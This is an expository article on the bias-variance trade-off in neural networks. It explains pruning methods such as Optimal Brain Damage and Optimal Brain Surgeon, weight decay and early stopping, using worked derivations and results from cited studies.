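# Structural stabilisation, regularisation and noise injection: three ways to trade bias against variance in neural networks

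## Bias, variance and the three ways to control them

Structural stabilisation, regularisation and noise injection help a neural network predict well on data outside its training set by controlling the trade-off between bias and variance, two sources of error in any model that learns from a limited sample. Bias is the error a model makes because it is too inflexible to capture the whole pattern in the data, whichever sample it learns from. Variance is how much a model's predictions depend on its particular sample, and it is high in very flexible models because they also fit the accidents of that sample. Measures that reduce one usually increase the other. Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (*Neural Computation*, 1995) describes all three techniques as ways to manage this trade-off.

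### Training error, test error and overfitting

In the simplest setting, the task is to predict a number t, the target, from a list of numbers x, the input. For a house, x might hold the floor area and the year of construction, and t the sale price. In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function. The output unit then computes the prediction as a weighted sum of the hidden units' results. The weights and constants are the network's free parameters. With ten inputs, each extra hidden unit adds twelve parameters: ten input weights, a constant and an output weight.

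Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the training error. This error is the average squared difference between prediction and target over the training set. Users care about the test error, the same average over new examples from the same source. A network with a low test error generalises well.

A low training error does not guarantee a low test error, and Bishop (1995) uses curve fitting to explain why in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*. Suppose the data come from a smooth curve, with a random error on each target. A polynomial with too few coefficients cannot follow the curve. One with too many also fits the random errors, and because fresh data have different random errors, its predictions get worse while its fit to the training data improves. This is overfitting. An intermediate number of coefficients gives the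 best predictions on average.

### Splitting the expected error

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) brought an exact version of this picture from statistics into neural-network research. Let g(x) be the average target among all cases with input x. Two houses of the same size and age still sell at different prices, so even g(x) misses individual targets. Targets vary around g(x) with variance σ², the label noise, and no function of x can achieve a lower expected squared error. Let f(x; D) be the prediction of a network trained on the set D. We want to know the average of (t − f(x; D))² for a new target t at x.

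Begin with D fixed, and insert g between the target and the prediction:

t − f = (t − g) + (g − f)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (t − g)², (g − f)² and a cross term, 2(t − g)(g − f). Averaging over new targets removes the cross term, because g − f does not depend on the new target and t − g averages to zero by the definition of g. This leaves σ² + (g − f)².

Next let D vary. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size, training a network on each, and averaging all their predictions at x; call this average f̄(x). Insert it in the same way:

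g − f = (g − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

After squaring, the cross term again vanishes, because g − f̄ is the same for every training set and f̄ − f averages to zero. So the expected squared error at x is

σ² + (f̄(x) − g(x))² + average over D of (f(x; D) − f̄(x))²

that is, label noise plus squared bias plus variance. Training can change only the last two.

One of Geman and colleagues' illustrations uses 100 measurements of a smooth curve, with random errors of standard deviation 0.2, so σ² is 0.04. A predictor that passes through every measurement has no bias at the measured inputs, but it copies each point's random error, so its variance there is also 0.04. Its expected squared error on a new measurement at one of those inputs is 0.08, twice the unavoidable minimum. A fixed curve chosen without looking at the data has no variance, but its bias may be large.

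Bias and variance are hard to measure outside such constructed cases, because both depend on how a model would behave across training sets that nobody has drawn. In one set of experiments, Geman and colleagues generated 100 independent training sets from a known rule, trained a model on each, and compared the average prediction with the known g(x). With real data g(x) is unknown, so an estimate of the bias tends to include some of the label noise.

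The derivation above relies on squared error, but language models and most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof that the same sum of noise, bias and variance holds for cross-entropy. A Bregman divergence measures how far a strictly convex function F, at one point, lies above its tangent line at another. Setting F(p) = p² gives squared error, and setting F to negative entropy leads to cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, the "average prediction" is an average of log-probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) proves that only Bregman divergences, up to an invertible change of variables, split cleanly in this way. Absolute error and the share of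 wrong answers do not, so a classifier's error rate does not divide into bias and variance terms that simply add up.

### When accepting bias pays

Reducing variance lowers the expected error only if squared bias rises by less than variance falls. For example, suppose we want to estimate an unknown mean μ from only a sample average with expected value μ and variance 1. Multiplying that average by a factor c between 0 and 1 gives an estimate with expected value cμ. Its squared bias is (1 − c)²μ², its variance falls to c², and its expected squared distance from μ is the sum of the two.

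| Factor c | Squared bias + variance if μ = 1 | Error | Squared bias + variance if μ = 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.09 + 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 + 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 | 9 + 0 | 9 |

Halving the average removes 0.75 of variance whatever the value of μ. If μ is 1, it adds 0.25 of squared bias, and the error drops by half. If μ is 3, it adds 2.25, and the error rises to two and a half times what it was. The halved average has a lower error than the plain one only when μ² is below 3.

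*Understanding Shrinkage Estimators* (Rasmusen, 2021) explains that the best shrinkage factor is μ²/(μ² + 1) when the variance is 1, which gives 0.5 for μ = 1 and 0.9 for μ = 3. The factor is always below 1, so a little shrinkage always helps. But the right amount depends on μ, the quantity being estimated, so Rasmusen calls this the oracle estimator. The James–Stein estimator partly solves this problem when there are three or more means to estimate at once. It computes a shrinkage factor from the data, 1 − (k − 2)/S, where k is the number of means and S the sum of the squared averages, and its total expected error is lower than that of the plain averages whatever the true means are. Neural networks generally have no such formula, so someone has to choose the amount of shrinkage, and the right amount varies from task to task.

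### Bishop's three routes

Each of the routes that Bishop describes has a number that plays the part of c.

Structural stabilisation controls the number of free parameters. A designer can choose the number of hidden units before training, or start with an oversized network and prune it by removing individual weights. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) gives the variance of a least-squares fit with p free coefficients and n training examples as about σ²p/n, so halving the number of coefficients reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of examples. Removing coefficients increases the bias or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Geman and colleagues found broadly this pattern when they varied the number of hidden units, although networks with more parameters than training examples can depart from it.

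Regularisation leaves the network large and changes what training minimises. The cost function becomes

E + λΩ

where E is the training error, Ω is a penalty that is large for solutions the designer considers implausible, such as sharply curved functions, and λ is the penalty strength. At λ = 0 the data alone decide; at a very large λ the penalty overrides them. The most common penalty, weight decay, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Its kinship with the shrunken average is close: the number w that minimises (m − w)² + λw², for a sample average m, is m/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 is the same thing as c = 0.5. Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Deep Learning*, a current textbook, still explain the benefit of a penalty as a reduction in variance bought with some increase in bias. (Readers who go back to Geman and colleagues should know that their λ, which belongs to a method of fitting smooth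 curves, runs the other way: small values there smooth more.)

Noise injection changes the training data but not the network or the cost function. During training only, a small random vector is added to each input before it enters the network, and a new vector is drawn each time the same example is used. The variance of this injected noise, η², has to be chosen, and it is separate from the label noise σ² already present in the targets. Bishop argues informally that the noise should help because it smears out each data point and makes it hard for the network to fit individual points precisely. The paper's main result is that, for small η², injecting noise amounts to adding a particular penalty to the cost function.

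The companion paper adds a fourth quantity, the number of training steps, since a network that stops training early has had less opportunity to overfit. Bishop also argues there for penalties over the alternatives in most applications, partly because λ varies continuously, which generally makes it easier to tune than a whole number of hidden units.

The meaning of "regularisation" has broadened since 1995. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017) note in *Regularization for Deep Learning* that the older neural-network literature reserved the word for a penalty term, whereas they apply it to any supplementary technique that aims at better results on the test set. By that definition, all three of Bishop's routes are regularisation. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) use the word just as broadly in *Regularisation in neural networks*, and place noise injection, pruning and penalties in different branches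 of one taxonomy. Here "regularisation" means only a penalty added to the cost function, because comparing the routes requires separate names for them.

### Choosing the amount

Training error cannot guide the choice because it is lowest when nothing controls variance, with the most parameters, λ = 0 and no injected noise. The observation that a method looks better than it is when judged on its training data dates from the early 1930s, according to Arlot and Celisse.

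The remedy is to keep some data out of training. In the simplest version, the hold-out method, the developer splits the data once, trains a network on one part for each candidate value of λ (or η², or the number of units), and picks the value with the lowest error on the other part. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. In V-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the examples into V groups of about equal size, trains V times, leaving out a different group each time, and averages the V errors on the left-out groups. When V equals the number of examples, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

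Arlot and Celisse show that cross-validation usually overestimates the error somewhat, because each network trains on fewer examples than the final one will. Leaving out less data reduces this bias, but smaller groups give noisier estimates and more groups require more training runs. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) therefore treats the number of groups as a choice that needs justification, whereas most users accept it as a neutral default.

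Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation tracks the average error of models fitted to many different training sets better than the error of the one model at hand. This is hardly a problem for choosing λ, since the bias–variance decomposition splits that same average. A more important problem is that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because every example is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors in different groups correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. A small gap between two values of λ may therefore be due to chance, although comparing two models is in some respects easier than estimating the error of either.

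Researchers normally test the chosen value on data that played no part in choosing it, because the value was selected partly by luck and its cross-validation error tends to be too low. Opperman and colleagues did this on ten datasets, five of numerical records and five of images. They set aside 10% of each dataset for the final test and tuned each technique by 15-fold cross-validation on the rest. They then trained every network 15 times and compared it with a plain network that used none of the techniques. Pruning and a penalty on the squared weights each gave a statistically significant improvement on one dataset. Dropout, a form of noise injection that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, helped on two. Randomly disturbing the weights worsened results on several.

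These were small networks on modest datasets, the largest with about 70,000 examples, so the counts are weak evidence about large models. They are consistent with the shrunken average, where the same factor helped at μ = 1 and hurt at μ = 3. The plain networks were also a strong baseline, because Opperman and colleagues had tuned basic settings such as the number of layers for them too. Choosing the size of a network is itself structural stabilisation, so there may have been little excess variance left for a penalty to remove.

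## Changing the number of hidden units and removing weights

Structural stabilisation, whether by choosing few hidden units or by pruning, should increase bias and reduce variance.

### What an extra hidden unit adds

For a network with d inputs, M hidden units and one output, the number of free parameters is

p = M(d + 1) + (M + 1) = M(d + 2) + 1

A network with ten inputs has 13 parameters if it has one hidden unit, 121 if it has ten, and 1,201 if it has a hundred.

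A larger network can compute anything a smaller one can, because setting an extra unit's output weight to zero gives back the smaller network, but the reverse is not true. With a single hidden unit, the prediction is one S-shaped ramp, which only rises or only falls as the input moves along a straight line. If the average target g(x) rises and then falls, the ramp cannot follow it, and the network misses the same part of the pattern whichever training set is used. This systematic error is bias. Two units can combine to form a hump, and more units can add more bends.

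The extra bends also let the network fit random errors in the targets, which raises the variance. Arlot and Celisse give the variance of a least-squares fit as σ²p/n. With 100 examples and label noise σ² of 0.04, this is about 0.005 for the 13 parameters of a one-unit network and 0.024 for the 61 parameters of a five-unit network. These figures are only a rough guide, because a neural network's prediction does not depend linearly on the hidden units' weights and training often stops before the training error reaches its minimum.

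### Measuring bias and variance against the number of units

Geman and colleagues tested the expectation on a problem with two inputs. Each point lay in a rectangle 12 units wide and 3 high, and the wave x₂ = sin(πx₁/2) split the rectangle into two classes, with a target of 0.9 above the wave and −0.9 below it. In an ambiguous version, they gave each point the target for a random position within one unit of it, so points near the wave could receive either target.

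They measured bias and variance for each network size from 1 to 15 hidden units (5 to 61 parameters), using the method of 100 independent training sets described earlier, with 100 points in each set and 3,000 training steps.

As Geman and colleagues added hidden units, bias fell and variance rose, but the best size depended on the task. Total error was lowest with 15 units on the unambiguous problem and with a single unit on the ambiguous one, even though a single unit's ramp-shaped output cannot follow a wave. Five-unit networks on the ambiguous problem had a squared bias of about 0.05 and a variance of about 0.13. The average prediction of all 100 five-unit networks was close to g(x) except at the ends of the rectangle and at the peaks and troughs of the wave, but the individual networks differed widely. Most of their error therefore came from the particular 100 points each was trained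 on.

The second experiment used 1,200 images of digits handwritten by 12 people. Each image was 16 by 16 pixels, and each pixel was black or white. To make the task harder, Geman and colleagues flipped each pixel with probability 0.2. They set aside 600 images for measurement, drew training sets of 200 from the rest, and trained 50 networks for each number of hidden units up to 24 (only 10 at 24). With 256 inputs and ten outputs, each hidden unit adds 267 parameters, so even the one-unit network had 277 parameters for 200 training images, and the 24-unit network had 6,418.

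Training time mattered as much as size. A network with four hidden units reached its lowest test error after about 100 training steps. With further training, it fit the training data better, but its variance and test error rose. To compare sizes, Geman and colleagues therefore stopped training each network when its test error was lowest. Bias then mostly fell and variance mostly rose with the number of units, but variance dipped again for the largest networks. They attributed this dip to incomplete training and perhaps to the early stopping. The experiment also probably understates the variance, because two training sets of 200 drawn from the same pool of 600 share about 67 images on average. The digit results support the classical picture less clearly than the wave results do.

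### Choosing which weights to remove

To prune an oversized network, the designer trains it, ranks the weights by how much their removal would hurt performance, deletes some of the lowest-ranked, retrains the rest, and repeats. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there.

Deciding which weights to remove first is difficult. In a polynomial, the highest powers can go first because they produce the sharpest wiggles, but a neural network has no such natural order. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed ranking weights by how much deleting each one would increase the training error. Measuring this directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and running the network on the whole training set each time, so they estimated it from the shape of the error around the trained weights.

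Suppose each weight w_i changes by a small amount δ_i. A Taylor expansion gives the change in training error:

ΔE ≈ Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ h_ij δ_i δ_j (i ≠ j)

Here g_i is the slope of the error along weight i, and h_ij is the second derivative of the error with respect to weights i and j. The h_ij form the Hessian matrix. A diagonal entry h_ii measures how sharply the error curves upward when only weight i changes. An off-diagonal entry h_ij measures how the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of the other.

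Le Cun and colleagues simplify this with three approximations:

- Training has reached a minimum, so every slope g_i is zero.
- The error is nearly quadratic near that minimum, so terms beyond the second derivatives are negligible.
- The off-diagonal terms are negligible too, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs.

Deleting weight k while leaving the others alone means δ_k = −w_k and δ_i = 0 for the rest, which leaves

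ΔE = h_kk w_k² / 2

This score is low if the weight is small or if the error barely curves along it. A weight of 1 with h = 2 scores 1, whereas a weight of 0.5 with h = 20 scores 2.5, so deleting the larger weight should increase the error less.

Computing all the diagonal entries of the Hessian takes about as much work as computing the slopes, which training already does at every step. Computing the full Hessian would have taken far more work, because it has about 6.5 million entries for a network of 2,600 parameters.

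### Letting the other weights adjust

Hassibi and Stork objected to the third approximation in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), reporting that the Hessian had large off-diagonal entries in every problem they had examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps those entries and can adjust all the remaining weights when it removes one.

The task is to delete weight q while choosing the other changes so that the error rises as little as possible. In matrix form, the problem is to minimise ½ δᵀHδ subject to δ_q = −w_q. Adding the constraint with a multiplier μ and setting the derivative to zero gives

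Hδ + μe_q = 0, so δ = −μH⁻¹e_q

where e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. The constraint fixes the multiplier: the q-th entry of δ is −μ[H⁻¹]_qq, which must equal −w_q, so μ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. Substituting back gives both the adjustment of the other weights and the cost:

δ = −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q and ΔE = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq and the cost reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage score.

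A network with two weights shows the difference. Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, with h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 2 and h₁₂ = h₂₁ = 1.8. The Optimal Brain Damage score for deleting w₂ is 2 × 0.25/2 = 0.25. Now let w₁ move by an amount d as w₂ goes to zero. The change in error is

½(2d² − 2 × 1.8 × 0.5 × d + 2 × 0.25) = d² − 0.9d + 0.25

which is smallest at d = 0.45, where it equals 0.0475. So w₁ moves from 1 to 1.45 and takes over most of the work of w₂, and the true cost of the deletion is less than a fifth of the first estimate. The formula agrees: the determinant of H is 4 − 3.24 = 0.76, so [H⁻¹]₂₂ = 2/0.76 ≈ 2.63, and 0.25/(2 × 2.63) ≈ 0.0475.

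The methods always rank two weights in the same order, but they can rank three weights differently. Suppose the network has a third weight w₃ = 1, with h₃₃ = 0.4 and no interaction with the other two.

| Weight | Size | Optimal Brain Damage score | Optimal Brain Surgeon score |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| w₃ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Optimal Brain Damage deletes w₃, which raises the error by 0.2, while Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes w₂, which raises it by only 0.0475. Retraining w₁ and w₂ after deleting w₃ can remove only part of this difference. If Optimal Brain Damage had deleted w₂ instead, ordinary retraining would also have moved w₁ to 1.45 and reached the same low error as Optimal Brain Surgeon.

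### Ranking by size alone

Magnitude pruning is simpler than either method because it deletes the smallest weights without using the curvature. As Hassibi and Stork point out, this amounts to assuming that the error has the same curvature in every direction and that no weights interact. In the table it happens to pick w₂, the best choice.

Magnitude pruning can also go wrong for trivial reasons. If a designer records the floor area of a house in square feet instead of square metres, each input value becomes about 10.8 times larger, and the weights on that input can be 10.8 times smaller without changing any prediction. Magnitude pruning would then delete those weights much sooner. The Optimal Brain Damage score does not change, because h grows by the square of the factor by which w shrinks.

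Le Cun and colleagues tested the curvature-based score on a network for reading handwritten and printed digits, which had 2,578 free parameters and was trained on about 9,300 examples. Deleting weights by this score raised the training error much less than deleting the smallest weights, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same scale. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the interactions and higher-order terms that the method leaves out became important.

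With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues removed about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, before the training or test error changed much. This is strong evidence that most of the parameters were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that removing them reduced variance, since the test error stayed roughly level instead of falling.

Hassibi and Stork compared all three methods on a network with nine weights that computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In one trained network, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight without which the network could not solve the problem, even after retraining. Starting from other initial weights, those two methods sometimes deleted the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

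On the MONK's problems, three standard classification puzzles, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without changing test accuracy. The original networks had already been trained with weight decay, and two of the three scored 100% on the test set, so there was little or no accuracy left to gain. A network for pronouncing English text is a better test of generalisation. Hassibi and Stork reduced it from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell by about 11%, from 5,259 to 4,701.

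Both scores estimate the increase in *training* error, and neither measures variance. They help to find weights that can be removed with little damage, but the hope that the test error will improve rests on the general argument about network size. Hassibi and Stork note that their method has no rule for when to stop, so the designer has to use held-out data to decide what fraction of the weights to remove. A network pruned to 1,000 weights also has some variance that a network designed with 1,000 weights would not have, because a different training set might have led to a different 1,000 weights being kept.

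The Hessian is impractical for large networks because its inverse has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, or a trillion for a network with a million weights. Many later experiments therefore use magnitude pruning, followed by long retraining to repair the damage.

### Whether smaller size explains the gain

Early pruning research assumed that pruned networks generalise better because they are smaller. By the 2010s this had become harder to believe, because researchers were training networks large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, and in that range larger networks often had lower test error. Pruning should then have increased test error, yet moderate pruning often reduced it. Opperman and colleagues still list this as an unresolved contradiction in 2026.

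Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) give the most careful test of the usual explanation in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. They pruned five image classifiers: LeNet on the MNIST digits, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In each round they removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitude, reset the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to its high early value, and retrained. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and chose what fraction of the weights to remove by the error on held-out images.

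This procedure changes two things at once. The network gets smaller, but it also trains for much longer, with the learning rate repeatedly jumping up and decaying. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain and the network has had roughly ten times its original training. Jin and colleagues separated the two changes with two controls:

- In the first, a dense network (one with all its weights) went through the same number of steps on the same learning-rate schedule, but without any deletions.
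- In the second, the network simply became narrower, with each version at 80% of the previous width, and trained for the standard time.

They ran these comparisons on the original data and on data in which they had replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones. The test errors (%) for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Wrong training labels | Dense, standard training | Pruned | Dense, on the pruning schedule | Narrower |
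|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 14.3 |
| 30% | 31.5 | 15.5 | 28.2 | 17.4 |
| 60% | 62.7 | 25.5 | 59.5 | 26.8 |

On the original labels, the dense network with the long schedule did as well as the pruned one, so the gain from pruning came from the extra training. The other networks showed nearly the same pattern. The pruned network and the dense network with the long schedule had errors of 7.7% and 7.6% on ResNet-20 and 23.4% each on ResNet-50, while on ResNet-32 the dense network did better, with 29.0% against 29.9%. LeNet was a partial exception, because a variant of pruning that also reset the surviving weights to their early values reached 1.5%, against 1.8% for the long dense schedule. Narrowing the network gave higher errors than pruning on four of the five networks.

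With wrong labels, the result reversed, and narrowing recovered most of the gain from pruning while the long schedule recovered only a small part. Jin and colleagues report that pruning improved on standard training by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points with 15%, 30% and 60% wrong labels, though the last gain is about 37 points when calculated from their tabulated errors. Across all networks and noise levels, the long dense schedule did worse than pruning in 9 of 13 cases. The narrower versions of the three CIFAR networks came within 2.1 points of the pruned ones, and the narrower versions of LeNet did better than the pruned ones by up to 4 points.

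The training loss on individual examples explains the difference. With 15% wrong labels, dense VGG-16 fitted almost everything, with an average loss of 0.03 on the correctly labelled examples and 0.06 on the wrongly labelled ones. The pruned network's losses were 0.31 and 3.28, so it had learned most of the real pattern and very little of the noise. To check that this lowered the test error, Jin and colleagues trained a dense network from scratch on only the examples that the pruned network classified correctly. Its test errors at the three noise levels were 8.8%, 10.1% and 17.8%, lower than those of the pruned network.

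Although Jin and colleagues did not measure bias and variance separately, their results fit the classical account closely. Random wrong labels are label noise, and a network that reproduces them makes predictions that vary with the training sample. Removing parameters helps when there is a lot of noise to fit. When nearly all labels are correct, there is much less of this variance to remove, and the benefit practitioners had attributed to smaller size came mostly from longer training.

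Which weights were removed mattered less than the early work suggests. Random deletion beat magnitude pruning in 9 of the 13 cases with wrong labels, but on the original data it was no better and often slightly worse. Le Cun and colleagues measured the training error just after deletion, whereas Jin and colleagues measured the test error after extensive retraining, so their findings do not contradict each other. When labels are noisy, a poorer fit to the training set can be an advantage.

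The evidence comes from five image classification tasks with artificial labelling errors, and real ones are rarely this frequent or this random. But Jin and colleagues found some mislabelled and ambiguous pictures among the ordinary training examples that pruned networks fitted worst, so the same mechanism may operate on a smaller scale in ordinary datasets.

### Pruning experiments from 2025 and 2026

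Recent results on clean data mostly show small gains at mild sparsity and losses at higher sparsity. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an image classifier's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.87% with all its weights, 85.27% with 70% of them, 84.86% with half and 83.72% with 10%. After each round of pruning, the network was retrained from its original random weights, so longer continuous training is a less likely explanation for the 0.4-point gain than it was for VGG-16. When the 10% network was given new random starting weights in the same positions, however, its accuracy dropped to 80.92%. The two versions had the same number of parameters and the same connections, so the parameter count cannot explain the 2.8-point difference, which came from their starting weights.

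Mild pruning also lowered the error of small regression networks in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), which covers networks from 10,000 to 200,000 parameters. The paper attributes this to a regularising effect, but its results fit poorly with the idea that the networks had too many parameters. The average error of unpruned networks fell steadily with size, from 0.9–1.9% at 10,000 parameters to 0.3–0.4% at 200,000. Pruning also helped the smallest networks most, though they should have had the fewest surplus parameters. Heavy pruning hurt small networks most, and in one deep, narrow network of 10,000 parameters, removing 99% of the weights raised the error by up to 70 percentage points.

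*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) tests a different kind of generalisation, to images from sources absent from training. The method learns which weights to switch off in a trained network and leaves the others unchanged. With 20–40% of the weights removed, the networks matched or beat their dense versions. On TerraIncognita, one of five benchmarks, the network with 20% removed had the highest accuracy, ahead of eleven dense alternatives. Because the remaining weights are not retrained, the extended-training explanation does not apply in its simple form. But learning which weights to remove is itself a form of fitting, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of network size either.

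Noisy labels still produce the largest effects. With 25% wrong labels, *SAFE* (2025) found that test accuracy fell, rose and fell again as sparsity grew. This pattern is associated with networks that have more parameters than training examples.

For language models trained on plentiful text, pruning offers a smaller model at the same quality. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, a later study with the same lead author as the VGG-16 experiments, pruned models of 58 to 468 million parameters during training, with over 80 combinations of schedule, sparsity and training length. They found that the final loss depends on the average number of parameters over the course of training. A model that began large and ended small reached about the same loss as a dense model whose constant size equalled that average. The best schedules started pruning after a quarter of the computation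 and finished after three quarters. Their formula for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the average parameter count, D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and A, B, E, α and β are positive constants fitted to the results. The loss falls whenever N rises, so the formula has no size at which extra parameters begin to hurt. This is what the bias–variance argument predicts for models that had more than 200 training tokens per prunable parameter: variance is small, and removing parameters mainly adds bias.

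### Finding the right size

The number of hidden units can only change by whole units, and each unit can add many parameters. With ten inputs, going from one unit to two nearly doubles the number of parameters. In the digit networks of Geman and colleagues, each unit added 267. Pruning allows smaller changes, since a designer can delete a single weight, but retraining after each deletion would be too slow for all but very small networks. Jin and Carbin's team removed a fifth of the remaining weights at a time, so their candidates were networks with 100%, 80%, 64%, 51% of the weights and so on.

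Each size also needs its own training run, and usually more than one, because the outcome depends on the random starting weights. Comparing ten sizes by ten-fold cross-validation takes 100 runs, or 500 if each is repeated with five different sets of starting weights. Pruning saves some of this work because each sparser network starts from the one before it, whereas networks of different widths are each trained from scratch. Jin and colleagues did not train their whole series of narrower networks for as long as the iteratively pruned ones, because that would have taken about ten times as much computation.

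Some designers use the scores to guide their own changes to a network instead of removing weights automatically. Le Cun and colleagues charted the scores for an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters and found several large groups of weights that contributed little. They removed an entire layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set but by only 50% on the test set, and the network misclassified fewer test digits.

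## Adding a penalty to the cost function

Whereas pruning either keeps or deletes each weight, regularisation keeps them all and adds a penalty λΩ to the training error E. A weight therefore stays large only if its size lowers E by more than it raises λΩ.

For weight decay, Ω is half the sum of the squared weights, ½ Σ w_i², and its slope along weight i is simply w_i. A step of gradient descent with learning rate γ therefore changes w_i to

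w_i − γ(∂E/∂w_i + λw_i) = (1 − γλ)w_i − γ ∂E/∂w_i

With γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by 0.1% and then applies the usual correction from the data. A weight that received no corrections would halve in about 700 steps.

### How much each direction shrinks

Weight decay does not shrink all weights in the same proportion. In the companion paper, Bishop derives the amounts for a training error that is quadratic around its minimum w*:

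E = E₀ + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon use to score weights. At the new minimum w̃, the slope of the penalised cost is zero:

H(w̃ − w*) + λw̃ = 0

The off-diagonal entries of H make the weights interact. Bishop removes the interactions by measuring the weights along new axes, the eigenvectors of H. Along eigenvector j the error curves by a fixed amount, the eigenvalue h_j, and the equation splits into one equation per direction:

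h_j(w̃_j − w*_j) + λw̃_j = 0, so w̃_j = h_j/(h_j + λ) × w*_j

The factor is close to 1 when h_j is much larger than λ, so the penalty barely matters, and close to zero when h_j is much smaller than λ. The shrunken average, with its factor of 1/(1 + λ), is the case of a single weight with h = 1.

The sum of the factors is the effective number of parameters, the number of directions in which the data rather than the penalty determine the weights. The table shows the factors for a network with three directions.

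| Eigenvalue h_j | λ = 0.4 | λ = 4 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Effective number of parameters | 2.67 | 1.88 | 0.94 |

The network always has three parameters, but at λ = 4 it behaves roughly as if it had 1.88. Since λ can take any positive value, the effective number of parameters can take any value between 0 and 3, whereas pruning can only leave 3, 2, 1 or 0.

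The pruning example, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5, h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 2 and h₁₂ = 1.8, shows what this means for individual weights. The eigenvectors of the Hessian correspond to the sum of the weights, with eigenvalue 3.8, and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.2, so the data fix the sum much more firmly than the difference. With λ = 0.2 the factors are 0.95 and 0.5, so the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.425 and the difference from 0.5 to 0.25. The new weights are about 0.84 and 0.59, so the smaller one has grown. Weight decay divides the sum more evenly between interchangeable weights, whereas Optimal Brain Surgeon reached nearly the same sum by deleting w₂ and raising w₁ to 1.45.

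Random errors in the targets move w* furthest along the directions with small eigenvalues, so shrinking the weights along those directions can remove a lot of variance for little added bias. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that weight decay in a linear network selects the smallest weight vector that solves the problem, which removes components irrelevant to the training data (directions with h_j = 0). They also proved that, with the right λ, it suppresses part of the effect of label noise.

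The derivation is exact only for a quadratic error. In a neural network the Hessian changes as the weights move, so the factors apply only near one minimum.

### Why stopping early has a similar effect

Without a penalty, gradient descent on the same quadratic error reduces the distance to w*_j by a factor of 1 − γh_j at every step. If the weights start at zero, then after τ steps

w_j = [1 − (1 − γh_j)^τ] × w*_j

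When γh_jτ is small, the factor in brackets is about γτh_j. For a small eigenvalue, the weight-decay factor is about h_j/λ. The two match when λ = 1/(γτ), so 1/(γτ) acts as the penalty strength. With γ = 0.005 and 50 steps, 1/(γτ) is 4. The comparison for the three-direction network is as follows.

| Eigenvalue h_j | Weight decay, λ = 4 | Early stopping, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
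| 10 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Sum | 1.88 | 2.14 |

Both methods learn the directions that the data determine well and suppress the others, though early stopping separates the two groups more sharply. After 200 steps the three factors are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.63, so the effective number of parameters grows with training time. This is consistent with Geman and colleagues' digit networks, whose test error began to rise after about 100 steps.

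Bishop considers early stopping largely ad hoc, because the result depends on the random starting weights and on the path that training takes from them. But it takes less computation than tuning a penalty, because one run gives the results for every stopping time, while each value of λ requires a separate run.

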